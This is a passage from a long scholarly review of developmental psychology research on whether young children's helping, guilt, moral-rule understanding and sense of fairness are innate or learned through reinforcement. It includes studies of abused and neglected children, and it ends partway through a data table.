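The design rules out several mundane explanations. Frustration at being held can't explain the difference between the last two groups, because parents restrained the children in both. Relief that the man's struggle was over can't explain it either, because he stopped reaching after the same few seconds whether or not he got the object. He also never went on to finish the tower or the picture, so seeing them completed can't be what calmed the children.

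Hepach and colleagues conclude that the children were genuinely concerned for the man's welfare. Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, object that pupils also widen with surprise, attention and mental effort. A child who has seen an event left unfinished may still be thinking about it. She may also have adopted the man's goal as her own, wanted order restored, or hoped to join in until the other adult ended the game. Any of these would produce the same measurements.

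Hepach and his colleagues tested some of these alternatives in later experiments, with mixed results. In *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016), children became more aroused when they saw one adult respond to another's need in the wrong way, but not in a control condition without people. This is evidence against the explanation that children merely like order.

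The same paper reports an experiment in which objects were scattered on the floor and the adult needed only some of them. Beeler-Duden and Vaish stress that two-year-olds picked out the ones he needed. Pletti and colleagues stress that children with wider pupils were faster to pick up an object whether he needed it or not, and that many children kept collecting after he had everything. Perhaps the children knew what he needed and were also enjoying themselves. Pletti and colleagues add that each experiment in this series used a new procedure and that nobody had directly replicated any of the results.

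The pupil experiment is evidence against the idea that two-year-olds help mainly for credit, but it does not rule out a subtler reinforcement theory. If a child's life has gone better whenever the people around her got what they wanted, she might have learned to value seeing someone get what he wants, no matter who helps him.

Concern for a person in pain also differs from whatever makes a toddler pick up a crayon. Hepach (2017), in *Prosocial Arousal in Children*, acknowledges that children show no particular emotion, such as sympathy, when they clear an obstacle out of someone's way.

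### Joining in

Pletti and colleagues think toddlers hand things back because they like doing things with people. In *Happily Unhelpful*, Hammond and Brownell (2018) surveyed more than 500 families with children aged one to four. Most parents reported that their children's help with chores was sometimes no help at all. A child who cheerfully unfolds the towels, for example, is taking part without making the work easier.

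*Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* reports that children of about 18 months helped regardless of how much the other person needed it, while preschoolers favoured those in need. It also notes that before most helping experiments, the infant and the experimenter warm up by getting used to handing objects to each other. In 2014, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck questioned the role of such warm-ups. They found that toddlers readily helped an adult after a simple back-and-forth game, but helped much less without one.

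This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the helping rates in these experiments as a measure of natural altruism, because the rates partly reflect what happened in the previous few minutes. But it doesn't show that the game taught the toddlers to help. A few turns of play could hardly create the motive, but a wary child could easily learn from them that this stranger is friendly, or that they are playing a game of passing things. Either an inherited readiness to cooperate with people who cooperate or a year of learning that people who take turns are fun would produce the same result.

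Joining in explains less of children's helping once they are two. Warneken (2015) describes an experiment in which cans rolled off a table without their owner noticing. Two-year-olds reliably returned the cans, but didn't do the same in matched situations where nobody needed help. The owner hadn't reached, grunted or looked at the children, so they weren't responding to an invitation to join in. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers also help whether or not anyone is watching and whether or not the recipient thanks them.

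The difference in age may explain much of the disagreement. *The Social Origins of Human Prosociality* proposes that infants begin helping in their first year as a way of taking part, without intending to benefit anyone, and that this intention develops during the second year. On this view, an 18-month-old who hands someone a marker is still developing that intention.

Neither motive does much to support the reinforcement-only account. If infants help because they enjoy shared activity, then shared activity is a social reward, but their enjoyment of it still needs to be explained.

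### What parents teach

By 18 months, children have had more practice at helping than Warneken and Tomasello assumed. Dahl (2015), in *The Developing Social Context of Infant Helping in Two U.S. Samples*, collected descriptions from 76 mothers and filmed 51 families at home. Most of the infants were helping from around their first birthday, so an 18-month-old would have about six months of experience. On an earlier conference poster, Dahl (2012) reported that mothers praised younger children more than older ones for helping, possibly because they had come to expect help from the older ones. This roughly matches how trainers reward a behaviour often at first and less once it is established.

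Dahl and his colleagues tested whether encouragement makes infants help more, in an experiment described in Science News' *How to help your toddler be helpful (with caveats)*. The researchers pointed out to some infants that a person had dropped something and couldn't reach it, asked whether they wanted to help her, and gave positive feedback. Among infants aged 12 to 15 months, those who were encouraged helped twice as often as those who were not, and they continued to help more in several later trials without encouragement. Encouragement made no difference among infants aged 15 to 18 months.

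This is the best evidence that social experience increases helping, because the researchers supplied the experience themselves. It is less clear that reinforcement caused the increase, because the infants received hints as well as praise. A one-year-old can learn what the problem is from hearing "She can't reach it", and what to do from a question about helping. An infant who already wanted to help, but had not understood the situation, would benefit from these hints even if praise had no effect on him. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some infants only the hints and others only the praise.

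The older infants' indifference also has two possible explanations. They may have had all the training they needed at home, or their motive may no longer have depended on anyone's response. Either way, toddlers aged 20 months, like those in the cube experiment, are too old to show whether praise helps to *start* the behaviour, so the finding that praise made no difference to them does not conflict with Dahl's result.

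A larger study suggests pressure may matter more than praise. Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Infants to Help*, visited 273 infants aged 16 months in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the north of England, and saw 221 of them again at 22 months. Each mother asked her infant to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve into a box. The researchers rated how insistent she was and how much she relied on asking, pleading and explaining. In a separate task, an experimenter dropped cups, a bottle and its lid, and didn't thank the infants who returned them.

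In all three places, infants with more insistent mothers were more likely to help the experimenter. The odds of helping were about one and a half times as high for each extra point on the 0-to-3 insistence scale. Pleading and explaining, which were common only in England, had no reliable link with helping there. Infants in rural Uganda, where families need children to do chores, had the most insistent mothers and helped the experimenter most.

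A mother who repeatedly tells her infant to pick up a cup may be reinforcing obedience, because the nagging stops when he obeys. But such infants went on to help a stranger who neither nagged nor thanked them, so whatever they had learned did not depend on hearing their mothers' voices. The study also doesn't establish whether insistence led to cooperation, since mothers may insist more with infants who usually cooperate. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. Within each place, infants with more insistent mothers obeyed more, but the English infants put more objects in the box than the Ugandan infants did, even though English mothers were the least insistent of all.

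Infants also seem to learn particular ways of helping by watching, without reward. Hay and colleagues cite a study in which 16-month-olds became more helpful after seeing someone help, but only in the same task, and the effect depended on how the infants had previously got on with the person who needed help. The associative account would predict this result, which suggests that copying teaches infants *how* to help more than it makes them generally helpful.

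### What praise is worth

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Warneken told Science News (*Ape Aid*, 2007) that "learning and experience are involved in altruistic helping". He and Tomasello describe infants as naturally altruistic in *The roots of human altruism* (2008), but say that feedback from other people becomes important as children grow older. Beeler-Duden and Vaish, who believe that toddlers help from an inner motive, accept that praise may encourage helping when it first appears. On the other side, researchers who stress upbringing rarely claim that reward alone explains helping. *How, not whether* (2018) urges psychologists to look beyond explicit teaching and rewards to the everyday activities in which families include their infants.

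The concessions don't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about where the motive to help comes from. Beeler-Duden and Vaish argue that helping gives children a "warm glow" and that this pleasure leads them to help again. If so, the pleasure of helping reinforces it. That would refute the reinforcement-only account only if the glow were unlearned.

Praise raises the same problem, because the social-drive and reinforcement-only accounts both predict that toddlers will respond to it. If a smile from a stranger makes a one-year-old help again, the reason may be that humans inherit a liking for approval. Or he may value smiles only because his parents' smiles have come before food and comfort, and he has generalised from their faces to a stranger's.

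A better test would compare a smile with something that predicts comfort just as well but isn't social. Parents could switch on a particular lamp before every feed from birth. After a few months, researchers would see whether the baby learned a new action, such as kicking to move a mobile, as readily when it turned on the lamp as when it made a stranger smile. If smiles get all their value from milk and warmth, the lamp should work about as well, provided it had come before milk as often as smiles had. If the baby kicked much harder for the smile, that would be a reason to think he had inherited some of his liking for it.

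## Guilt, rules and fairness in young children

In the experiments on comforting and helping, someone else had usually caused the trouble. When children cause it themselves, adults scold them, punish them and make them apologise, so guilt is the moral feeling that punishment seems most likely to create. A toddler who looks miserable beside a broken vase may just have learned to expect a scolding.

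### Guilt, shame and fear of punishment

Vaish's *The prosocial functions of early social emotions* (2018) describes guilt as concern for someone who has been harmed, combined with the awareness of having caused the harm, and says that it makes people want to put things right. Shame is the feeling that one's whole self is a failure, and it makes people withdraw. Fear of punishment is only about what will happen to oneself. Suppose a boy has broken his sister's doll. He feels guilty if it bothers him that she has lost her doll because of him, ashamed if he thinks he is a horrible boy, and afraid if he expects his mother to punish him.

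When a boy has broken a doll, we can't always tell from his behaviour whether he feels guilt, shame or fear. Guilt should make him mend the doll, while shame and fear should make him hide it. But a frightened boy might also mend it if mending things has got him out of trouble before.

### A teddy bear that falls apart

Guilt has no distinctive facial expression, and children seldom do serious damage while a researcher is watching, so psychologists trick them into thinking they have. Pamela Cole, Karen Barrett and Carolyn Zahn-Waxler introduced this "mishap" procedure in 1992, and Grazyna Kochanska of the University of Iowa has since used it to follow children through their early years.

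In the version that Kochanska and Aksan describe in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (2006), an experimenter the child already knows brings out an object, explains that it is very special to her and makes the child promise to be careful. The researchers have rigged the object to break dramatically when the child handles it. The experimenter expresses mild regret and waits a minute. Then she asks what happened, leaves the room for half a minute, and comes back with an intact copy to show that everything is fine. Coders score signs such as looking away, tensing up, confessing and apologising, and combine them into a single guilt score.

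In *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood*, the experimenter presents a teddy bear as her favourite childhood toy, sticks it to the wall with Velcro and leaves the room. When the child pulls it down to play, an arm and a leg fall off, and the experimenter returns about two minutes later. While she is away, a parent sits across the room, filling in questionnaires and trying to stay neutral. The researchers told parents about the deception beforehand, and four refused to allow it.

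In *Guilt in young children* (2002), Kochanska and her colleagues staged mishaps for 106 children at 22, 33 and 45 months. Children who reacted strongly at one age tended to do so at the others. Most signs of guilt declined as the children got older, but bodily tension increased, perhaps because they were learning to hide their distress. Children who had shown more guilt were less likely to break rules at 56 months.

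Children whose mothers relied on power-assertive discipline (forcing or threatening a child into obeying) showed less guilt. If guilt were a learned fear of punishment, we would expect these children to show more, since they have more to fear when they break a toy. Kochanska and Aksan suggest that harsh discipline makes children resentful, so they blame someone else for what they have done. Harshly treated children might instead have learned to hide their feelings. Children who feel little guilt may also provoke harsher discipline, but harsh discipline predicted less guilt later even when the researchers controlled for earlier guilt.

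Toddlers who were wary of unfamiliar people and toys had higher guilt scores than bold ones. This could mean that fear contributes to guilt, or that the coders were partly counting fear, because a frightened child also looks away and tenses up. Kochanska and Aksan think it is premature to separate guilt from shame in very young children, who tend to show a blend of bad feelings. *The Autonomic Signature of Guilt in Children*, a small study, illustrates the difficulty of separating them. After the mishap, 12 of the 14 children tried to repair the toy and 10 avoided the experimenter's gaze, so at least eight did both.

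### Who knocked over the tower?

A child might repair a toy because she feels guilty, because she feels sorry for its owner without feeling responsible, or because she likes fixing things. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2016), in *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior*, separated these motives by varying who caused a mishap and whether it harmed anyone. They tested 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds.

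The Atlantic's *Why You Should Guilt Trip Your Kids* describes how the children played with a marble track next to a tower of blocks. An experimenter claimed to have built the tower with great care, asked the children not to damage it and turned her back. Then a marble knocked part of it down, and she said "Oh no" in a mildly sad voice. Depending on the version, either the child or another adult seemed to be to blame. In other versions, the same accident harmed nobody.

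Three-year-olds did the most to repair damage when they had caused it and it had harmed someone. Two-year-olds did more when the damage had harmed someone, whether or not they had caused it. Vaish told The Atlantic that the older children were showing "the beginnings of real guilt and real conscience".

This sequence suggests that children don't need to inherit guilt as a separate emotion. Concern for others appears earlier, and a child who already feels it may become capable of guilt when she understands that she caused the harm. But a history of punishment could produce the same results. Adults scold children more for harm than for harmless accidents, and scold the culprit rather than the bystander. They are also most likely to demand amends from a child who has caused harm, and three-year-olds have had a year more of this than two-year-olds. Vaish herself notes that adults constantly prompt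 children to apologise, whether or not the children are sorry, and that looking guilty probably spares them some punishment.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) measured children's pupils to look for a motive behind the repairs. In the earlier pupil experiment, two-year-old bystanders relaxed when someone helped the man, no matter who it was. Here, three-year-olds who had caused the damage relaxed if they repaired it themselves but stayed aroused if somebody else did. Two-year-olds showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Children who had not caused the damage relaxed equally whether they or somebody else repaired it.

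Vaish interprets this as children's wish to restore the relationship with the person they have harmed. But a child who expects to be in trouble also has a reason to make the repair himself, because nobody will forgive him for a repair that someone else made. To distinguish between these motives, researchers could let children repair an object whose owner has not seen the damage and will never hear about it. A child who only fears blame could then calm down no matter who made the repair, while a guilty child should still want to make it himself.

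### Discipline works differently on different children

Kochanska suspected that timid and bold children acquire a conscience in different ways. She often measures conscience by leaving a child alone with attractive toys that his mother has told him not to touch, or with a game that he can win only by cheating.

In *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (1997), Kochanska reports observing 103 two- and three-year-olds with their mothers and testing most of them again at four and five. Among fearful toddlers, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four. Among fearless toddlers, a secure relationship with a responsive mother predicted a stronger conscience instead, at both four and five. Kochanska and Aksan report that the pattern also appeared when researchers measured fearfulness by how much children sweated in response to emotional stimuli.

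Kochanska thinks a mild rebuke makes a timid child anxious enough to remember the rule, but not so anxious that he can think only about his mother's anger. A bold child barely notices a mild rebuke, and if his mother shouts until he reacts, he is likely to be angry with her and to learn little about why he should behave. He is more likely to adopt her rules if he enjoys being with her and wants to cooperate.

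If this is right, the same telling-off punishes different children differently. To predict a child's conscience, we would need to know what kind of child he was as well as everything his parents had rewarded and punished. The simplest account of reinforcement, that parents can produce any character they like by choosing the right rewards, would therefore be wrong.

The reinforcement-only account is compatible with this finding, because it allows children to inherit different sensitivities to punishment, and fearful children are wary of strange toys as well as of angry mothers. The account has more difficulty explaining the bold children, because their mothers seem to have influenced them through affection. A defender would have to say that these children learned to value their mothers' company because it had brought food and comfort.

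Nobody assigned the mothers to be gentle or warm, so some other difference between families could explain the results. We also can't assume that the toddlers' fearfulness was inherited. Kochanska and Aksan report that it is only weakly stable over the early years, with correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so experience could change it considerably. The discipline findings still matter for research on callous-unemotional traits, since many researchers think fearlessness contributes to those traits.

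### Hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it

A child could feel terrible about breaking a rule and still think the rule is only what adults want. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed that children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Moral rules, such as the one against hitting, protect people from harm and injustice. Conventional rules, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to school, keep a group's activities orderly and could easily have been different.

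In 1981, Judith Smetana interviewed 44 children aged between two and a half and nearly five at two American preschools. The children thought it was worse to hit someone or take someone's apple than to leave the rug during story time or put toys away in the wrong place. They were also more likely to say that the moral offences would still be wrong if the school had no rule against them. In other studies, preschoolers have said that hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it.

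Three-year-olds also enforce rules when they aren't the victims. Vaish, Missana and Tomasello (2011), in *Three-year-old children intervene in third-party moral transgressions*, had a child and two puppets each make a picture or a clay sculpture. When one puppet left and the other destroyed its work, the children protested. Their protest may express moral indignation, but it doesn't show that they distinguish a moral rule from the rules of a game, because children this age are quick to enforce rules of any kind. According to Heyes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2022), they will also tell a puppet "No, it does not go like this!" when it fails to copy what an adult did.

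In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that the interviews isolate morality either. He lists three marks by which researchers identify a moral rule: breaking it is serious, is wrong because it hurts someone, and would be wrong whatever the authorities said. He objects that taking the last cookie without offering to share it is morally wrong but not very serious, while going to work naked is serious but breaks only a convention. Some Jews also believe that dietary laws bind them only because God commanded them. Prinz suspects that most rules have both a moral and a conventional part. For example, taking one's shoes off indoors is a convention in Japan, but a guest who refuses is being disrespectful.

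Prinz has shown that the three marks don't define morality, but children might still use something like them. When Larry Nucci interviewed religious Christian and Jewish children, most said that stealing would be wrong even if God had made no rule against it, but that working on the Sabbath would then be all right. Children make this distinction early, and it needs an explanation whatever we call it.

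### Do adults teach children enough to learn this?

Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky argue that the speech children hear fits many different grammars, so if children all settle on the same rules, they must begin with a bias towards them. Susan Dwyer applied this argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, to morality in 1999. Children begin to separate moral rules from conventional ones between the ages of two and three, though their parents punish both kinds of offence and don't explain the difference. Parents also raise children in very different ways, yet children around the world seem to end up with the same distinction. Dwyer concluded that children have an innate capacity for it.

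Prinz thinks this is the right kind of argument for a nativist to make, but he thinks children get more information than Dwyer supposed. He cites research showing that parents tend to meet moral offences with force and talk about rights, and breaches of convention with reasoning and talk about social order. Studies in Japan and India have also found different responses to the two kinds of offence. Children also learn the difference from playmates, because a child who wears pyjamas to school gets laughed at and a child who starts fights makes enemies. Prinz once watched four toddlers of about 18 months at a party. They showed no remorse when they hurt each other. Their parents reacted angrily, made them sit in the corner or told them to say sorry, but none got angry about bad manners.

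Dwyer could reply that children condemn acts they have never seen anyone punish, such as murder with an axe. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to hurt people, which covers murder with an axe. He asks nativists to find a moral inference that children make without enough instruction to explain it, and says he knows of none.

Anger can't be the only clue, however. Parents also shout at a child who runs into the road, and he learns that roads are dangerous, not that he has wronged somebody. To put hitting in a separate category, he has to notice what it does to the victim. Nucci and Turiel reported in 1978 that preschoolers often reacted when another child did something morally wrong, but mostly left adults to object to breaches of convention. So the information is available to a child who cares about it. Turiel thinks children work out the distinction between moral and conventional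 rules from experiences like these, although Prinz describes him as believing that it is unlearned.

This leaves the question of why a victim's tears matter to the child, on which Prinz concedes a lot. He counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to it, which is a stricter test than being unlearned. He allows that humans may be biologically prone to care about each other and to enjoy company, and he is not surprised that another person's scream upsets us, since it means trouble is near. He denies only that any of this amounts to a moral faculty. His argument therefore challenges the moral-core account, but much of what he accepts would fit easily into the social-drive account.

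Moral reactions in people raised without moral teaching would be better evidence for a moral core. Prinz considers the case of Victor, a boy of about 12 who came out of a French forest in 1799, apparently after growing up alone. His teacher, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, tested whether he had a sense of justice. When Victor had done his lessons well and expected praise, Itard threw his books around the room and dragged him towards a dark closet he had used for punishment. Victor had always submitted when he deserved to be punished, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted and called this "incontestable proof" that Victor could feel injustice.

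Victor's violent reaction to a punishment he didn't deserve is not evidence of an untaught sense of justice, because Itard had already spent a long time punishing him for stealing. And as Prinz says, even a rat can react violently when it gets a punishment instead of the reward it expected.

### Learning a rule from three examples

Shaun Nichols and his colleagues offer a different reply to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They think a child can learn from the examples she doesn't encounter as well as from those she does. In their 2016 paper "Rational Learners and Moral Rules", they ask why people think many moral rules forbid doing harm but not letting it happen, though few parents explain the distinction.

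Imagine a girl trying to work out a rule about other people's toys. The rule may be narrow, "Don't break them", or broad, "Don't break them or let them get broken". Suppose there are four ways to break a toy, such as stamping on it, and eight ways to let one get broken, such as leaving it on the stairs. The narrow rule then forbids four things and the broad rule forbids 12. For simplicity, suppose also that all these offences are equally common and that adults object equally often to anything the real rule forbids.

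She sees adults object three times, each time because somebody has broken a toy. If the rule is narrow, she had a 1 in 4 chance of seeing each particular offence, so the chance of seeing those three in that order is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. If the rule is broad, the chance is 1/12 × 1/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 1,728. Her observations are therefore 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. If she began with no preference, she should now be about 96 per cent sure that the rule is narrow. Even if she first thought the broad rule nine times as likely, she should now favour the narrow one by three to one.

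A child might infer, without being told, that letting a toy get broken is allowed, because she would probably have seen an adult object to it by now if it were forbidden. Adults made inferences of this kind when Nichols and his colleagues gave them a few examples of people breaking unfamiliar rules.

The same reasoning could help a child distinguish the rule against hitting from the rule against wearing pyjamas. If she hears objections to pyjamas only at school, she should soon suspect that the rule applies only there. She hears objections to hitting at home, in the park and at her grandmother's, so that can't be just a school rule. And because her playmates object to being hit even when no adult is around, she has reason to think that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said.

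This seriously weakens the claim that children could not learn so much from so little. But the argument depends on the girl seeing a fair sample of offences. Adults may seldom object to letting toys get broken only because they seldom notice it, in which case she would be wrong to conclude that it was allowed. She also has to think of both rules before she can compare them, so she must already distinguish between doing something and letting it happen. That distinction might be innate without being moral, since it is useful for understanding any kind of action.

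The arithmetic also leaves out motivation, since a learner could work out exactly what a rule forbids and have no wish to obey it. Nichols's account explains how children could know where a rule applies, but to care about the rule they need something else, whether fear of punishment, concern for the victim or a wish for approval.

### Morality as a cultural inheritance

Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, argues that psychologists have neglected another source of morality. Children may inherit it by learning from other people, much as they inherit the ability to read. Heyes distinguishes learning *from* people and learning *about* them. Children in West Africa learn from adults how to wash and ferment bitter cassava so that it doesn't poison them. They would probably die trying to discover this alone. A child who sees someone wince on touching a pan also learns that it is hot, but that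 person had no knowledge to pass on. Only learning from others allows morality to build up over generations, as cooking methods do.

Heyes says that adults can teach morality without meaning to, because it can "leak" out in their expressions and choice of words. She cites a study in which parents looked at a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents were as likely to say that a character should help someone from another group as someone from his own, but they mentioned fairness more often when the other person was from his own group. Their children could have picked up the idea that moral duties are stronger within a group, although the parents probably didn't realize they were conveying it.

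Heyes also defends reinforcement against the common objection that a girl who shares her toys only because her father praises her should stop when he leaves the room. A father can't praise every act of sharing, and experiments on rats and pigeons confirm that habits built on occasional reward fade slowly. The girl may also come to enjoy seeing a playmate's delight, because it has so often come just before her father's approval.

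This makes it plausible that a child could learn to share through reward and go on sharing, though Heyes admits that a generalised rule about sharing may require more than that. She also says she has so far failed to discover whether morality is culturally inherited, partly because researchers know too little about what children experience at home. In her 2022 paper, she makes the bolder proposal that humans follow social rules through simple learning processes they share with other animals, but that each generation uses conversation and correction to develop its children's ability to think and talk about rules. She presents this as a theory to test.

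Cultural inheritance easily explains differences between societies. It can also explain similarities, since people everywhere dislike being hit and have reason to pass on a rule against it. To show that it affects moral development, researchers need a moral behaviour that develops differently in children who grow up among different adults.

### Sweets in seven societies

Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe, Felix Warneken and colleagues found such a behaviour in "The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies" (2015). They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Each pair sat opposite each other at a device with two trays, and an experimenter put sweets on each tray. One child decided for both. She could pull one handle to give each child the sweets on their own tray, or another handle so that neither got anything.

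Sometimes the two trays held the same number of sweets. With some pairs of children, the experimenter also offered unequal divisions that gave the deciding child one sweet and her partner four. With other pairs, the unequal divisions gave the deciding child four and her partner one.

By middle childhood, children in all seven societies gave up their single sweet to stop a partner from getting four, and they did this more often than they refused equal divisions. Refusing the larger share appeared only among older children in Canada, the United States and Uganda.

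The widespread refusal might reflect an inherited dislike of being worse off than someone else. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal suggested in 2003 that capuchin monkeys have a rudimentary sense of fairness, because they often rejected a piece of cucumber if they saw another monkey get a grape for the same work. Critics pointed out that the monkeys also turned down cucumber when they saw a pile of grapes nearby, so they may just have wanted grapes. Brosnan and de Waal replied that the monkeys soon accepted cucumber again when the grapes were only in a pile. Prinz is unconvinced, because he thinks another monkey eating grapes is simply harder to ignore.

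Children who see four sweets go to somebody else may be frustrated in the same way, or envious. Their refusal may also be learned, because children everywhere compete with each other for things they want, and by middle childhood they have been doing so for years. Even if the dislike of getting less than others is innate, it needn't be moral, because a completely selfish child can have it too.

Refusing the larger share looks more like a principle, since the child gives up four sweets to avoid an unfair advantage. The pattern across societies suggests that children learn this from the people around them, and it isn't just a habit of rich Western countries, since children in Uganda also did it. Children in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal may care just as much about fairness. They may have accepted the larger share because they thought it was wrong to waste food, or because they planned to share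 the sweets afterwards.

Concern for the other child can't easily explain why some children refused four sweets, because refusing also meant that the partner lost his only sweet. A child who felt sorry for him would have done better to accept the sweets and share them. The children who refused seem to have followed a rule that divisions should be equal, even when that meant nobody got anything. If any part of the fairness in these results is inherited, the dislike of getting less is a more likely candidate than the rule against taking more.

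## Children who were abused or neglected

Most children learn that adults will pick them up and soothe them when they cry. An abused boy may instead have a father who slaps him for crying, and get no thanks for hugging his sister. If he comforts a crying playmate anyway, reward and punishment probably can't explain why he cares, because he has learned the opposite at home. If he ignores or hits the playmate, that may mean children need some minimum of decent treatment before they show concern.

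Abused children are an imperfect test of the reinforcement-only account because they may also have been treated kindly. Abusive parents are not cruel all the time, and an abused child may have a patient grandmother or go to a nursery where the staff hug anyone who falls over. He could have learned to comfort people from them. So an abused child who comforts others would be evidence against the reinforcement-only account but would not refute it. An abused child who doesn't comfort others may still have inherited a concern for them that abuse has damaged.

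### Nine abused toddlers

In 1985 Mary Main and Carol George, of the University of California, Berkeley, reported how 18 toddlers at day care responded when another child was upset. The toddlers were one to three years old, and all came from poor families under severe stress. Nine had abusive parents.

According to Growing Child Research Review's *ABUSED TOTS TAKE ON ABUSIVE PARENTS' WAYS* (1986), the nine toddlers who had not been abused showed concern, empathy or sadness at a third of the distress they witnessed, while the abused toddlers never did. The abused toddlers' reactions included shouting "Cut it out!", hissing, baring their teeth, and slapping or beating the crying child.

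Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the nine abused toddlers showed concern. If abused toddlers showed concern one time in three, like the others, and each of the nine saw only one child crying, the chance that none would show concern would be two-thirds to the ninth power, or about 1 in 38. They probably saw more crying, which would make the chance smaller. The bigger problem with such a small group is that these nine may not resemble abused children in general.

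The abused toddlers attacked other children for crying, which is much stranger than offering no comfort. Young children seldom comfort each other, as Bulgarelli and Jones found in their London nursery, so a lack of comfort alone would have meant little.

Simple reinforcement does not explain the attacks well. Hitting a crying toddler usually produces more crying, so a child who hit because he couldn't bear the noise usually wouldn't be rewarded with silence. Imitation is a better explanation, since "Cut it out!" sounds like something an angry adult would say. Association could also explain them. If crying at home often comes just before a beating, the sound should alarm a child wherever he hears it. Main and George thought the abused toddlers reacted to distress almost by reflex, with fear and anger, as their parents did.

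Three of the abused toddlers also did things that looked like comforting. In one often-quoted episode, a two-year-old boy patted a crying girl. When this upset her, he backed away, hissing and baring his teeth. Then he patted her again, and the patting turned into beating, which he kept up while she screamed. Main and George wrote that in these three children "caregiving and aggressive behaviors seemed to stimulate one another."

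The boy's pats are more directly relevant to inheritance than his blows are. On the social-drive account, the girl's distress may have troubled him, and he may then have lost control of his fear or anger when she didn't calm down. On the associative account, he may have learned two responses to a crying child, patting from the day-care staff and beating from home, and tried one after the other. He might also have just wanted her to be quiet.

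### Preschoolers on a playground

In *Physically Abused Preschoolers' Responses to Peers' Distress* (1990), Bonnie Klimes-Dougan and Janet Kistner looked for the same behaviour in older children, aged from almost three to five and a half. They watched abused and non-abused children, at most 22 in all, for nearly two hours each.

The researchers distinguished between distress that a child had caused and distress that he had only witnessed. This matters because a child who has just knocked someone over may still be angry with her or expect a scolding. As bystanders, the abused children more often reacted to another child's distress with aggression or withdrawal. They also caused more distress themselves.

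All these children went to day care regularly, so the abused ones had spent a lot of time with adults and children who did not hurt them. If children only needed a safe place to show concern for others, we might expect day care to have narrowed the gap, but the abused children still went home to the same parents every evening. The withdrawal is also hard to interpret, because a child may walk away from someone's crying because he is indifferent or because the crying upsets him too much.

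### Abused children still say that hitting is wrong

In 1984 Smetana, Kelly and Twentyman tested whether abused children who treat others badly do so because they think there is nothing wrong with it. They asked abused, neglected and other preschoolers about moral and conventional offences, much as Smetana had done in her earlier nursery interviews. All three groups thought that moral offences such as hitting were more serious than breaches of convention, and would be more wrong even without a rule against them.

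Smetana, Daddis and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Provocation on Maltreated and Nonmaltreated Preschoolers' Understanding of Moral Transgressions*, tested whether maltreated children more readily excuse harm when the victim started it. They described six moral offences to 17 physically abused children, 19 neglected children and 19 non-maltreated children from similar backgrounds. Each story had two versions, one in which another child had provoked the offence and one without provocation. Children in every group thought the unprovoked offences were worse and deserved more punishment. Maltreated children did not differ reliably from the others in their judgements of how serious the offences were or how much punishment they deserved.

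The groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. By the usual statistical standard, they had a good chance of detecting a gap between maltreated children and the rest only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Still, if the maltreated children had learned from their parents that hitting people is fine, their answers should have been very different from the other children's, and they were not.

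The moral-core account predicts this result, because it holds that basic evaluations survive harsh treatment even when behavior gets worse. But an abused child also has plenty of opportunity to learn that hitting is wrong. He knows better than most children how much it hurts, and his teachers object when he hits someone, as perhaps do the parents who hit him. It would be more revealing to ask him whether it is wrong for a father to hit his son. A boy who has only learned which acts get him into trouble should condemn hitting by children and excuse it in adults, while a boy who thinks hitting is wrong because of what it does to the victim should condemn both.

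Comparing the interviews with the day-care observations suggests that some abused children may know the moral rules, as Nichols's learner does, without caring about them. If so, a theory of how children learn moral rules would leave out much of what makes them behave well.

We can't be sure that sympathy and moral judgment separate in abused children, because the toddlers who attacked crying children and the preschoolers who condemned hitting were different children of different ages. A three-year-old may condemn hitting when a calm adult tells him a story, but forget that judgment when someone is screaming next to him. Even if the two can separate later, sympathy may have helped to form the judgment. A child who is bothered by a victim's tears could learn from them that hitting is wrong, and still believe it after years of beatings have made him stop caring about tears.

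The 1999 study comes closest to testing feeling and judgment in the same children, although thinking about emotions in a story is very different from feeling sorry for someone. Abused and neglected children differed in how they evaluated the emotions involved in the offences, but their ratings of seriousness and punishment were like those of the other children.

Maltreatment may also affect moral judgment in ways that these interviews were too simple to detect. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* cites evidence that adults who recalled more physical neglect were more willing to accept harming someone for a greater good. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports that teenagers raised in institutions judged accidental harm unusually severely.

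### Understanding what another child feels

An abused child might fail to comfort someone because he doesn't realise that she is sad. Cigala and Mori (2022), in *Perspective Taking Ability in Psychologically Maltreated Children*, studied this in 249 Italian preschoolers. Forty-three had suffered psychological maltreatment, which here meant neglect or witnessing violence at home. These children lived with their mothers in supervised communities, some of which treated the mothers for addiction.

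The researchers tested three kinds of perspective taking. They tested children's understanding of feelings by telling them stories and asking, for example, how the child and a friend would each feel in the same situation. They tested understanding of beliefs with tasks such as showing a child that a box of chocolate powder contains pencils. A child who understands beliefs knows that someone who hasn't looked inside will expect chocolate. They also tested whether children knew what a person standing elsewhere could see. An observer watched each child at kindergarten for three 45-minute sessions and counted kind and aggressive acts towards other children.

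| Average score or number of acts | Maltreated children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding feelings (0–100) | 47.6 | 58.4 |
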